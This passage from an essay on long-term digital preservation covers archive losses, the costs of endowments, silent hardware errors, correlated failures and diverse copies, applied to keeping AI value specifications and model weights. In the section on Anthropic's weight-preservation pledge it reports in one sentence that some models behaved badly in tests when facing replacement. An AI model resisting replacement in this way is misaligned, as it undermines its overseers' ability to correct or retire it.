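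Builders had already finished a backup centre at Gongju in May 2023, but in 2024 the government did not spend the 25.1 billion won set aside for its equipment, as Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The committee contrasted this with Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company that built a recovery centre after an earthquake and a typhoon, and tests it by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning.

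### Old tapes and discs

Custodians also destroy records on purpose because they need the space or the materials. The television camera on the Apollo 11 lunar module sent pictures in a format that home televisions could not show. Ground stations converted them for broadcast, which lost much of the detail, and recorded the original signal on tape in case the live relay failed. The relay worked, and nobody seemed to need the tapes. In 2009, after a search of about three years, NASA concluded that they were probably among the roughly 200,000 tapes it erased for reuse during a shortage in the early 1980s.

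About 45 reels disappeared this way. Broadcasters had kept recordings of the moonwalk, and NASA paid to restore the best of them, but the public lost the sharper version on the original tapes. A second set of those tapes would have helped only if someone outside the reuse programme had controlled it.

Another set of NASA tapes from the same decade survived. In 1966 and 1967 five Lunar Orbiter spacecraft photographed the Moon to help choose landing sites, and ground stations recorded the pictures on about 1,500 tapes. In the 1980s Nancy Evans, who worked on planetary data at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, refused to let the tapes be destroyed. She also acquired several of the refrigerator-sized drives that could play them and kept the drives in her garage for about two decades. Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing heard of the collection in 2007, moved it to an abandoned McDonald's at a NASA research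 centre, and got one drive working. In 2008 they released a picture of the Earth above the Moon's horizon that was far more detailed than the 1966 version.

These two cases complicate the archivists' view. The Lunar Orbiter tapes needed one person to protect them when they were at risk, and then survived with little attention. A large, funded organisation had the Apollo tapes in its care and erased them. Supporters of glass and other write-once media could fairly point out that nobody can wipe a glass plate and reuse it, though a custodian can still throw it away.

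The BBC's Domesday Project of 1986 is the standard example of a digital record that quickly became hard to read. It marked 900 years since the Domesday Book, a survey of English landholding, and more than a million people contributed text and photographs of their local areas. The BBC published the results on two videodiscs that needed a special player costing thousands of pounds, and within 15 years working players were scarce. Researchers wrote software that imitated the original computer, and engineers made new copies of the pictures from the master videotapes. In 2011 the BBC put the local material online.

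The rescue was possible only because the BBC had kept the masters, a few machines still worked, and people who had built the system were alive to help. All three conditions held after 16 years, but they probably would not have after 100.

Almost all of the records from the 1960 United States census survived, despite a story that they had been lost because only two machines in the world, one in Japan and one in a museum, could read the tapes. The story spread after a congressional report in 1990, and Margaret Adams and Thomas Brown of the US National Archives examined it in 2000. The tapes held detailed statistical records. The drives for them were obsolete by the mid-1970s, but the Census Bureau could still read the tapes, and by 1979 it had copied 640 of the 642 to a standard format. The two missing tapes held about 0.5% of the records. The completed census forms were on microfilm throughout.

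The true story supports the archivists' case better than the legend does, because the National Archives noticed in time that the records were worth keeping and the Census Bureau did the tedious work of copying them.

### Copies made by outsiders

MySpace, once the largest social network, announced in March 2019 that photos, videos and music uploaded before 2016 might be gone after a "server migration project". The Los Angeles Times' *MySpace loses 12 years of music uploads, an estimated 50 million songs* (2019) attributes the estimate in its title to the company, but the statement it quotes contains no number. KQED's *Myspace says it lost years of user uploaded music* reproduces a tweet by Andy Baio, a former Kickstarter executive, that gives the figure. Baio also doubted that the loss was an accident.

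One MySpace email to users said that staff would fix the problem. But another, quoted in Stereogum's *Myspace Confirms Loss Of 50 Million Songs Uploaded Between 2003 And 2015*, said that the files had been corrupted during the move and could not be recovered. The company had no backups, according to MIT Technology Review's *Myspace has lost all the music uploaded during its first 12 years*.

A group of academics had downloaded almost 500,000 of the songs between 2008 and 2010 to study them. TechSpot's *Internet Archive recovers half a million 'lost' MySpace songs* reported that they gave their copies to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, when they heard of the loss. The copies took up 1.3 terabytes and were less than 1% of the music. At that size per song, all 50 million would fill about 130 terabytes, and disks to hold them would cost about $2,000 at 2026 prices. A backup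 therefore depended less on the price of disks than on somebody at MySpace deciding that old songs by unknown bands were worth the trouble.

In early 2025, by contrast, outsiders began copying data before it was lost. US government agencies took down web pages and datasets after the change of administration, and librarians, researchers and other volunteers organised to save what they could, many through a new group called the Data Rescue Project. Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab released copies of more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the government's catalogue, totalling 16 terabytes. Some agencies restored pages after a court order.

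The volunteers could work quickly because the data was public, the law allowed copying, and many of them had practice from earlier changes of government. They could not replace the agencies that produced the data. A copy of a disease register receives no new entries after the day it is made, and the volunteers also have to find money to keep what they saved.

### Paying for an archive

The San Diego centre closed its own tape archive after the US National Science Foundation ended its funding in 2010. The archive had stored users' data since 1985 and held about ten petabytes when the funding ended. *Decommissioning a Large Data Archive* (Moore, Minor and colleagues, 2019) describes the closure, which took two years. The staff decided not to delete anything without its owner's permission. Between 10 and 20% of their first emails to owners bounced, so they searched the web for people who had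 changed jobs or names, retired or died.

Some owners moved their files to other research centres, and others to cheap USB drives. Nobody later asked for missing data, perhaps because little of value disappeared. But many of the files had sat unread for years, and people rarely ask for something they have forgotten. Moore and his co-authors rank a break in funding among the highest risks to data, because an archive without money soon becomes unusable. They wrote their account seven years after the closure, when they had already lost many of the details.

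An endowment, a sum invested to pay the bills, is the obvious protection. Rosenthal worked out in 2010 that if the cost of storing a copy fell by 30% a year, about 3.3 times the first year's cost would pay for it forever, because 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on adds up to 1/0.3. He doubted that prices would keep falling so fast. If costs change by a fraction g each year and the fund earns interest r, the sum needed is

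```
endowment  =  first year's cost  /  (1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r))
```

With interest at 4%, this gives:

| Yearly change in cost | Endowment, in multiples of the first year's cost |
|---|---|
| Falls 30% | 3.1 |
| Falls 10% | 7.4 |
| No change | 26 |
| Rises 2% | 52 |
| Rises 4% or more | no sum is enough |

Storing the example page of rules for an AI system would cost almost nothing, but somebody would still have to check the copies. If that work cost $10,000 a year and pay rose by 2% a year, the institution would need $520,000. Many charities could raise that much. It would be harder to find trustees who will neither spend the money on something else nor forget what it is for.

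### Losses and successes that go unreported

No one can turn these cases into a rate of loss. Dearborn and Meister write that institutions seldom describe their failures openly, because they fear for their reputations. They compare this with the "file drawer" problem in science, where researchers publish positive results and leave the others unpublished. Barbara Sierman of the Dutch national library started an online collection of damaged files in 2012, but no such effort has won support across the field. Most losses that become public are either too large to hide, like G-Drive, or happen at institutions willing to discuss them, like the one in North Carolina.

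Successful preservation gets even less attention, because its only visible result is that nothing is lost. Between 2017 and 2019 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory read 121 petabytes from 29,000 old tape cartridges and moved the data to new equipment, according to Balthaser and Hurlbert (2020). If the laboratory had lost data on the scale that MySpace did, newspapers would have covered it. News reports can also exaggerate losses when they appear before anyone knows the outcome. *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (The Irish Times, June 2026) described a company that feared it had lost 20 years of records in an Indian data-centre fire.

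The cases are better evidence about causes, though even there the sample is skewed towards dramatic events. The custodian could have prevented each loss cheaply by keeping an independent copy, which supports the archivists' claim that care matters more than media over decades. The cases are weak evidence about longer periods, because the oldest of these digital records dates from the 1960s and the organisations responsible for most of them still exist.

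### Promises to keep AI models

AI companies have begun to make promises of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users valued older models, researchers might want to study them, and the models might have interests that matter morally. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to keep the transcripts.

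Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $4 per copy on tape or $30 on disk. The promise depends instead on the company surviving, its managers still wanting to keep it, and staff checking the copies and knowing where they are. Anthropic made the commitment as a policy statement, which users have no obvious way to enforce, and did not appoint an outside body to inspect the copies.

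A company can also fail, merge or come under new management. If an AI company went bankrupt, its model weights would probably be among its most valuable assets, so a buyer would have good reason to preserve the latest ones but perhaps not those of a model retired ten years earlier. The law may require deletion too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

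Secrecy makes a model's weights harder to preserve. A company that fears theft will keep few copies, encrypt them, and restrict who can reach them, so losing a key could be as final as losing the files. It also cannot count on copies made by outsiders, which saved a few of the songs that MySpace lost. A value specification is easier to preserve because the company can publish it without giving away the model. Libraries, critics and rival companies can then keep copies for their own reasons, and some of those copies may outlast the company.

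## Whether processors and memory make only rare, random errors

Even a custodian who never misses a check relies on computers, which sometimes make errors that no one notices. Finnveden's billion-year calculation assumes that errors are rare and random. Errors in memory chips fit this assumption fairly well. But roughly one processor in a thousand has a defect that makes it produce errors repeatedly, and a majority vote counted on such a processor may be worthless.

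### Flipped bits in memory

A soft error is a flipped bit in a chip with no defect. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, name neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging as the two main causes. Either kind of particle frees electric charge in the silicon, and if enough charge collects at one transistor, the bit changes. The chip is not damaged and holds the next value correctly.

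Servers use error-correcting memory, which usually stores eight check bits with each group of 64 data bits. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. The example page of rules fills 375 groups. At the error rate Finnveden used, and with corrections once a day, the chance that two bits in the same group would flip on the same day at any point in a billion years is about one in 13,000. Even then, the memory would report the error, and the computer could fetch another copy.

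Meta wrote in July 2025 that soft errors had fallen to about one fault per million devices, while silent errors, often caused by defects in the silicon, affected about one device in a thousand. Meta gave no time period for either figure, so the comparison is rough.

Error correction in memory can also fail. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one silent error to a single flipped bit in the memory of a GPU, the main kind of chip used to train AI models. The memory's error correction should have caught it but did not. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, had ruled memory out as a source of silent errors because error correction protects it. Both teams studied GPUs at ByteDance. One such failure does not show that memory often causes silent errors.

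A larger gap is that the check bits protect only what the processor sends to memory. If the processor calculates a wrong number, the memory computes check bits for that wrong number, and the check finds no error.

### The core that computed zero

A silent computational error is a wrong result that a processor produces without raising an alarm. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes the best-known case. Before decompressing a file, Meta's software calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One machine sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that had contents, so those files went missing from a database.

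Engineers eventually traced the fault to one of the processor's cores, number 59. When that core computed 1.1 to the power 53 and dropped the decimals, it always gave 0 instead of 156. It correctly gave 142 for the power 52, but for the power 107 it gave 32,809 instead of 26,854. When Meta added this calculation to its routine tests, other machines failed it too.

Repeating the sum three times on core 59 and taking a majority vote would still have given 0, because the core would have returned 0 each time. Von Neumann's theory of reliable computing allows for parts that fail far more often than this core did, but it assumes that they fail independently.

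### How many chips are defective

The fullest figures come from Google's data centres. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that the maker's tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million produce wrong results without signalling an error. The rate of these silent failures ranged from 318 to 1,857 chips per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better.

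The median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. The figure for AI chips, measured during real training work, was 916,000.

At Google, one chip in 1,000 is silently defective, and the median defective chip produces a wrong output every seven weeks. If every defective chip erred at that rate, the average across all Google's chips would be one wrong output per chip every 139 years. That average looks like the rare, random error that the theory assumes, but 999 chips in 1,000 make no such errors.

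For one common type of server, testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%. Engineers found 49% by following up crashes and other suspicious signs, and checks built into important services found the last 10%.

Alibaba, unlike Google, found most of its defective processors early. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million of Alibaba's processors over 32 months and found 361 per million that gave silent errors, 90% of them before the processors went into use. Alibaba's early tests found 326 defective processors per million, not far from the 479 defective machines per million that Google's early tests found. Afterwards, Google found almost 3,400 more per million and Alibaba only 35.

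Google's count includes chips that crash as well as those that fail silently, which explains part of the difference. Alibaba also counted only chips that failed a fixed set of tests, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty chips passed, so its figure of 361 is probably too low.

### Why tests miss them

A defective chip may fail only under a particular combination of conditions. One of Alibaba's processors failed a certain test only above 59°C, a normal working temperature, and several days of testing at lower temperatures found no errors. Errors also tended to flip the same bits each time a given program ran on a given chip, whereas soft errors would flip bits at random.

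*ITHICA* is the most detailed study of how these errors arise in ordinary processors. Its team, from Stanford and Google, made programs run individual instructions twice and compare the results. They tested more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of use as possibly faulty, and found errors on 100. Because these servers were already suspect, the result doesn't show how common such errors are among servers in general. In the main set of tests, running instructions twice found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs.

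On 14 servers that the team studied closely, most errors appeared only when an instruction ran after a particular sequence of others. When the team ran the failing instruction alone, repeatedly for 100 hours, the errors recurred on only one server. Six more servers that had failed earlier tests showed no errors in over 2,000 hours each.

When the two runs of an instruction disagreed, both were wrong 24% of the time. So running a calculation twice on a bad chip often exposes the fault, because the two wrong answers differ. The method cannot detect a chip that gives the same wrong answer every time, as core 59 did. This may partly explain why ordinary checks found six servers that the new method missed.

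GPUs are also hard to test. In ByteDance's experience, standard tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's data centres. Some produced errors every time the team reran the job that had exposed them, and others as rarely as once in 100 million reruns. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. In another case, a GPU that had failed a diagnostic test passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

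The studies disagree about the cause. Only a quarter of the 23 GPUs showed errors before ByteDance put them into use. Another quarter did within two months, and 40% did after about a year. Zheng and colleagues therefore blame wear, and the manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had slowly changed the electrical resistance of some circuits. Vavelidou and colleagues found errors on servers between six months and almost seven years old, and think manufacturing defects are a more likely cause than ageing alone. Both could be right, since a small defect might cause errors only after a year of heavy use, and 23 GPUs are too few to tell. Either explanation is a reason for custodians to keep testing machines after they pass.

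### What the errors do to AI models

Training an AI model uses thousands of GPUs together for weeks, so even rare faults turn up. Lei and colleagues built a system that checked calculations during training and ran it for 35 million GPU-hours. It caught 18 silent errors on 13 GPUs, and only three of the errors had caused any visible failure. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have a silent error about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites similar figures from two other companies. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent errors, and Google estimated one error every week or two.

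All 18 errors came from lasting faults in the GPUs. The system detected 13 of them in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed the GPUs it had identified. Removing GPUs would have made no difference if the errors had come from cosmic rays.

To study the effect on the models themselves, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. The errors in the gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model during training, were at most 5% of the true gradient. The models' overall error score stayed about the same, but their weights drifted away from those of the healthy copies. When the team adjusted already trained models on the bad machines, most did as well as on healthy ones,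 but some had sudden jumps in error, which in some cases ruined the model.

Jumps in error during training are hard to trace. Engineers at ByteDance restarted one training job ten times from the same saved point, and the error jumped in six of the runs, at different moments. A software bug would usually cause the jump at the same point each time.

Chip errors matter for any plan to preserve values in the weights of an AI model. If a faulty chip changes the weights during training, people will store the altered version. Every copy will match its checksum, because the checksum was computed from the altered weights and there was never a correct version to compare them with.

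### How one bad chip can spoil a scrub

Scrubbing relies on a processor to compute checksums, compare them and write repairs, and a bad chip can go wrong at each step.

A defective processor can cause an archive to reject a good copy. One of Alibaba's storage programs kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksum. After weeks of work, engineers found that the data was fine and that one processor sometimes miscalculated checksums. An archive that relied on this processor would have thrown away good copies and replaced them. Two of the ten defective processors that Wang and colleagues list as examples miscalculated checksums.

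A checksum check run on faulty hardware can accept a damaged copy. A miscalculated 256-bit checksum has practically no chance of matching the stored one by accident. But the check ends in a yes-or-no comparison, and a fault in that step could let any copy pass.

The worst case is a bad repair. Many archives save space by storing a spare block computed from several data blocks, instead of full copies. Here the spare block has a 1 wherever the letters t and o differ:

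```
block 1       01110100   t
block 2       01101111   o
spare block   00011011
```

If a disk fails and takes block 1 with it, the software can rebuild it by comparing block 2 with the spare block in the same way. Suppose the processor gets the last two bits of the spare block wrong:

```
block 2             01101111   o
spare block         00011000   (last two bits wrong)
rebuilt block 1     01110111   w
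```

The rule about the monitor would once again read "now" instead of "not". Wang and colleagues point out that codes of this kind do not detect wrong data, and a new checksum computed from the rebuilt block would match the block, error included. If one machine repairs the copies at every site, it can write the same mistake to all of them.

The risk grows with the size of the record. A processor that reads a gigabyte a second needs about 278 hours to scrub a petabyte. If it is defective and errs as often as Google's median chip, it has about a 20% chance of making at least one mistake in each pass. Checking the example page takes a few millionths of a second, so monthly checks over 1,000 years would take less than a second in total.

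Short exposure would make the risk to the page negligible if errors fell at random times. But a chip like core 59 fails on particular inputs, and if the page contained one of them, the chip would get it wrong at every check, so someone needs to repeat the check on a different processor.

### Using more than one machine

A custodian can prevent most of these errors with a few rules:

1. Two computers with different makes of processor compute the checksum before the record goes into storage, and the custodian accepts it only if they agree.
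2. A machine that finds a damaged copy does not repair it until another machine has confirmed the damage.
3. After a repair, another machine reads the new copy back from storage and compares it with the original checksum, never with a new one.
4. Nobody deletes the old copy until the new one has passed.

Engineers call checks like the third end-to-end, because they test the finished result instead of trusting each step along the way.

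The custodian could also have three machines do each check and take a vote. The formula for a vote between three copies, 3p² − 2p³, also gives the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen machines are defective, with p now the share of all machines that are defective. With 1,000 defective chips per million, p is 0.001 and the result is about three in a million. An archive would need new machines many times over, so the table also shows the chance that this happens at least once if the custodian replaces all the machines every ten years for 1,000 years:

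| Silently defective chips per million | One machine, defective at least once in 1,000 years | Two of three defective, for one set of machines | Two of three defective, at least once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 (Alibaba) | 3.5% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 26,000 |
| 1,000 (Google, overall) | 9.5% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,857 (Google, worst platform) | 17% | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 970 |

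Two defective machines would not usually corrupt the record, because they outvote the good one only if they make the same mistake on the same data. If their mistakes differ, no two machines agree, and the custodian knows to bring in a fourth. ByteDance's system for finding bad GPUs similarly runs the same job on two groups of machines and adds a third if the results differ. Zheng and colleagues note that voting cannot help if every group goes wrong identically, but consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent of one another. The odds in the table depend on the same assumption, and they would be worse if all three machines had chips of one design that failed alike.

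Repeating everything is expensive for large systems. Mitra and colleagues put the cost of duplicating a chip's circuits at more than 100% in extra area and energy, and the instruction-by-instruction checks in *ITHICA* made programs take about 2.2 times as long on average. Some calculations allow a cheaper check. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, and the sums of the rows have to agree:

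```
| 1 2 |   | 5 6 |   | 19 22 |   row sums: 41, 93
| 3 4 | × | 7 8 | = | 43 50 |

row sums of the second grid:  11, 15
1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93
```

If a faulty GPU had put 23 in place of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail. For a grid 4,000 numbers wide, the check takes about one multiplication for every 4,000 in the original calculation. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a working GPU, so Lei and colleagues had the system repeat only the suspicious calculations, when the GPU would otherwise have been idle. Checking only a sample of the multiplications kept the slowdown to 0.86%. They know of one silent error the system missed, in a part of the model it did not cover.

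Scrubbing a small file on three machines takes almost no resources by comparison. Safeguard code is harder to protect because it has to run correctly as well as survive. Meta warns that silent errors in deployed AI systems can bypass privacy or integrity rules. A faulty chip running a perfect copy of the safeguard code may still approve an action that the code forbids. Operators could run the code on two machines and allow an action only when both approve it. A single faulty chip could then block a permitted action, but it could not let a forbidden one through. This requires a second machine and a short wait for the slower answer.

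## Whether all copies can fail together

The calculations for three machines that vote, five copies of every bit and five separate sites all assume that failures are independent. Suppose a custodian keeps the example page of rules on two disks, each with a 1% chance of loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But suppose the disks share a room, and half of each disk's 1% comes from the risk of a fire that would burn both, which is called a common-mode failure. The chance of losing both is then just over 0.5%, about fifty times as high. Each disk is as reliable as before, so a custodian who examined them one at a time would not notice the added risk.

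### A shared cause in the five-site calculation

To Finnveden's calculation, in which each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of loss on any day, add a single cause that would destroy all five at once and has one chance in a million of occurring in any year. The yearly risks are:

```
independent losses   365 × (0.001)^5  =  0.000000000000365
shared cause                          =  0.000001
```

The shared cause is about 2.7 million times more likely than five separate losses on the same day. Toby Ord's estimate for natural catastrophes is also one in a million per year, and it leaves out wars, so that figure is not especially pessimistic. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that machines can survive disasters that would ruin people, but machines would have to survive nearly all of them to change the result much.

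| Years | Chance of losing everything, independent losses only | Chance with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 27 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.7 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2,700 | all but certain |

A sixth site would make losing every copy to independent failures a thousand times rarer, but it would leave the last column unchanged. A custodian planning for 1,000 years could accept the shared cause, since the record still has a 99.9% chance of surviving. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion years, the combined risk of loss from all shared causes would have to stay below about one in 100 billion a year.

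### Faults that nobody has noticed

Many shared causes do not destroy every copy at once. Two disks from the same bad batch, for example, are likely to fail within months of each other, which may leave time to save the data if somebody notices the first failure. Baker, Shah, Rosenthal and colleagues modeled this situation in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006).

Faults can be visible, meaning the custodian learns of them at once, or latent, meaning they stay hidden until somebody reads the data. A crashed disk is a visible fault, and a flipped bit in a file that nobody opens is a latent one. With two copies, the data is in danger from when one copy goes bad until the custodian repairs it. For a latent fault, that period includes the time it takes to find the damage.

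Let L be the average time before a latent fault occurs, D the average time to detect it and R the time to repair it. The correlation factor, α, lies between 0 and 1 and shortens the wait for the second fault, which comes on average α × L after the first. If α is 1, the faults are independent. The chance that the second copy fails before the custodian has repaired the first is about (D + R)/(α × L), and a first fault comes about once in every period of length L, so

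```
average time until both copies are lost  =  α × L² / (D + R)
```

This leaves out a factor of two, because either copy can fail first. It also ignores visible faults, which matter little when latent faults are common.

In their example, each disk has a visible fault every 1.4 million hours on average and a latent fault five times as often, and repairs take 20 minutes. If nobody checks the copies, the pair lasts 32 years on average and has a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking three times a year cuts D to 1,460 hours, raises the average to about 6,100 years and lowers the 50-year risk to 0.8%. With α at 0.1 instead of 1, the average falls to about 610 years and the risk rises to 7.8%.

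The same reasoning extends to a third copy, which multiplies the average by α × L/(D + R), or about 192 × α for these disks:

| Correlation factor α | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,100 years | 1.2 million years |
| 0.1 | 610 years | 12,000 years |
| 0.01 | 61 years | 120 years |

With α at 0.005, a third copy adds nothing, because the next fault usually comes before anyone has found the last one.

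In the formula, doubling L by buying better disks quadruples the average, and checking twice as often doubles it. But Baker and colleagues found that a high-grade disk cost about 14 times as much per gigabyte as a consumer one but was about half as likely to fail in five years, while more frequent checks cost little. They therefore favoured frequent checks, automatic repair and extra copies over expensive disks, but thought extra copies worth buying only if they were reasonably independent.

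Nobody had measured α for an archive, so the model's value of 0.1 is an illustration. The model also assumes the second fault happens after the first, but a fire can destroy both copies at once, leaving no time for repair. A custodian has to add such causes separately, as in the five-site calculation.

### Failures that spread

*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) covers a year of failures in dozens of Google's storage cells, each a group of thousands of machines. About 37% of the failures came in bursts, in which two or more machines went down within two minutes of each other. According to Loughran's 2011 summary in *Reading*, most shared failures stayed within one rack, whose machines have the same switch and power supply, and planned work such as operating-system upgrades caused many of the outages.

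Ford and colleagues calculated that a model that ignores these bursts of shared failures overstates data availability by a factor of at least a hundred. Faster repair helped only when shared failures were rare, and each extra copy helped less when such failures were common. Keeping copies in separate cells worked best.

Most of these failures lasted less than 15 minutes, so they made data unavailable but did not destroy it. They are strong evidence that machines in one building do not fail independently, but weaker evidence about permanent loss. Past records are also a poor guide to very rare shared events, according to a commentary on the study, also titled *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*. In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, Nath, Yu and colleagues similarly found from records of real failures that past patterns were little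 use for predicting the largest ones.

OVH, a French cloud company, had four separately named data centres side by side on one site in Strasbourg. On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one of them and part of a second, and staff switched off the other two. Some customers lost both their data and the backups they had paid for. One was Bati Courtage, whose backup was in the same building as its server. In 2023 a French court ordered OVH to pay Bati Courtage more than €100,000.

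Copies stored far apart can still fail together if they depend on the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the fault through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Macs and computers running Linux kept working. The crash destroyed little stored data, but a faulty update to a program that repairs or deletes files could do far more harm if it spread as quickly, because the damage might stay hidden.

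### Drone strikes on three cloud facilities

AWS divides each of its 39 regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Fire and the water used to fight it added to the damage. AWS said that two of its three UAE zones were significantly impaired (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). In April a second Bahrain zone went down, taking that whole region offline (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

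Six months later AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*). AWS has not said how much data its customers lost. S3 files that existed only in Bahrain were presumably lost, although AWS says it designs S3 for 99.999999999% durability.

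If zones failed independently, and each was lost once a century and took a month to replace, a region with three zones would lose a second one during the repair about once in 20,000 years. Among 39 such regions, this would happen about once in 500 years. In 2026 it happened in two regions within about two months.

The two regions were hundreds of kilometres apart, but they were not independent because Amazon owned the buildings in both. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the United States military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A sixth site in another country would have been safer if someone other than Amazon had run it.

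Most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Those who could not recover often faced legal restrictions. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that some banks, hospitals and government agencies had to keep their data inside national borders, so they could not legally move it to a working region. Such laws would not restrict a published page of rules, but they might restrict model weights or secret safeguard code.

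### Separate programmers, same mistakes

If one faulty program can damage every copy, the obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs, which engineers call N-version programming. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

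Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and as many as eight failed on some inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that these programs did not fail independently. Later analysis found that several programmers had made equivalent mistakes, and that quite different mistakes had also caused failures on the same inputs.

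Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this could happen even if the programmers never spoke to one another. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each program has a 50% chance of getting a hard input wrong but gets all the others right. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. If two programs' failures were independent, both would fail on one input in four million, but here both fail on one in 4,000.

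Algirdas Avižienis, who pioneered N-version programming, and his colleagues replied that the experiment had not followed the method properly, because the students were inexperienced, the acceptance tests were too weak, and every program was in the same language. Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the assumption that the versions fail independently, and had never said that N-version programming was useless.

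In their own data, groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed about 19 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Three versions are therefore worth having, but an engineer can't calculate their joint reliability by multiplying their individual failure rates. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if teams were forced to use different methods, and each method were strong where the others were weak, their programs could in theory fail together even less often than independent ones. To arrange that, someone has to know which inputs are hard for which method.

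An archive is an easier case than a missile launcher because two scrubbing programs with different bugs will seldom write exactly the same wrong bytes, so their disagreement can stop a repair until a person looks at it. The inputs most likely to make both programs fail are probably things like a disk that fills up halfway through a repair, and the custodian can test both programs on those. An institution that had a single AI model write every version would probably lose much of the benefit, because the model would likely misread the specification in the same way each time.

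### What diversity costs

The best protection against common-mode failure is to make the copies differ in every way that might matter. *Achieving Digital Permanence* (Blum and Beyer, 2018) advises keeping copies in separate failure domains, meaning places or systems that no foreseeable disaster would hit together. It sorts failures into 20 kinds by cause, speed and extent, and notes that a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. For example, an offline copy on another continent would survive an asteroid strike but is an awkward way to restore one customer's deleted records.

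Since yearly risks from separate shared causes roughly add up, the largest one dominates. With invented but plausible rates, a record might face these odds:

| Shared causes still present | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's failure, bad update, regional war, worldwide catastrophe | 0.35% | 3% |
| Bad update, regional war, worldwide catastrophe | 0.15% | 22% |
| Regional war, worldwide catastrophe | 0.05% | 61% |
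| Worldwide catastrophe only | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

Removing one shared cause of failure at a time can reduce the risk less than hoped. A custodian chooses the wrong cause to remove by spending the whole budget on distance between copies while a single company runs all the sites.

Keeping copies in different places means paying for another site and the traffic to it. Large companies that want to survive the loss of a region have to pay for a second one, and Christian expects some to hire a second cloud provider as well. For a small archive the cost is trivial, but it is hard to find sites that do not depend on the same country, owner or electricity grid.

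Keeping copies on different media protects against a defect in one kind of device, but it costs more. At the prices that IBM's tape specialists gave, storing two copies of a petabyte costs about $4,000 in cartridges if both are on tape, and about $17,000 if one is on tape and the other on disk. Staff also need to know how to run both systems, and Blum and Beyer warn that managing many platforms can take up all of a team's time. The variety may also be smaller than it looks, because IBM makes the drives for all brands of LTO tape and three companies make nearly all hard disks.

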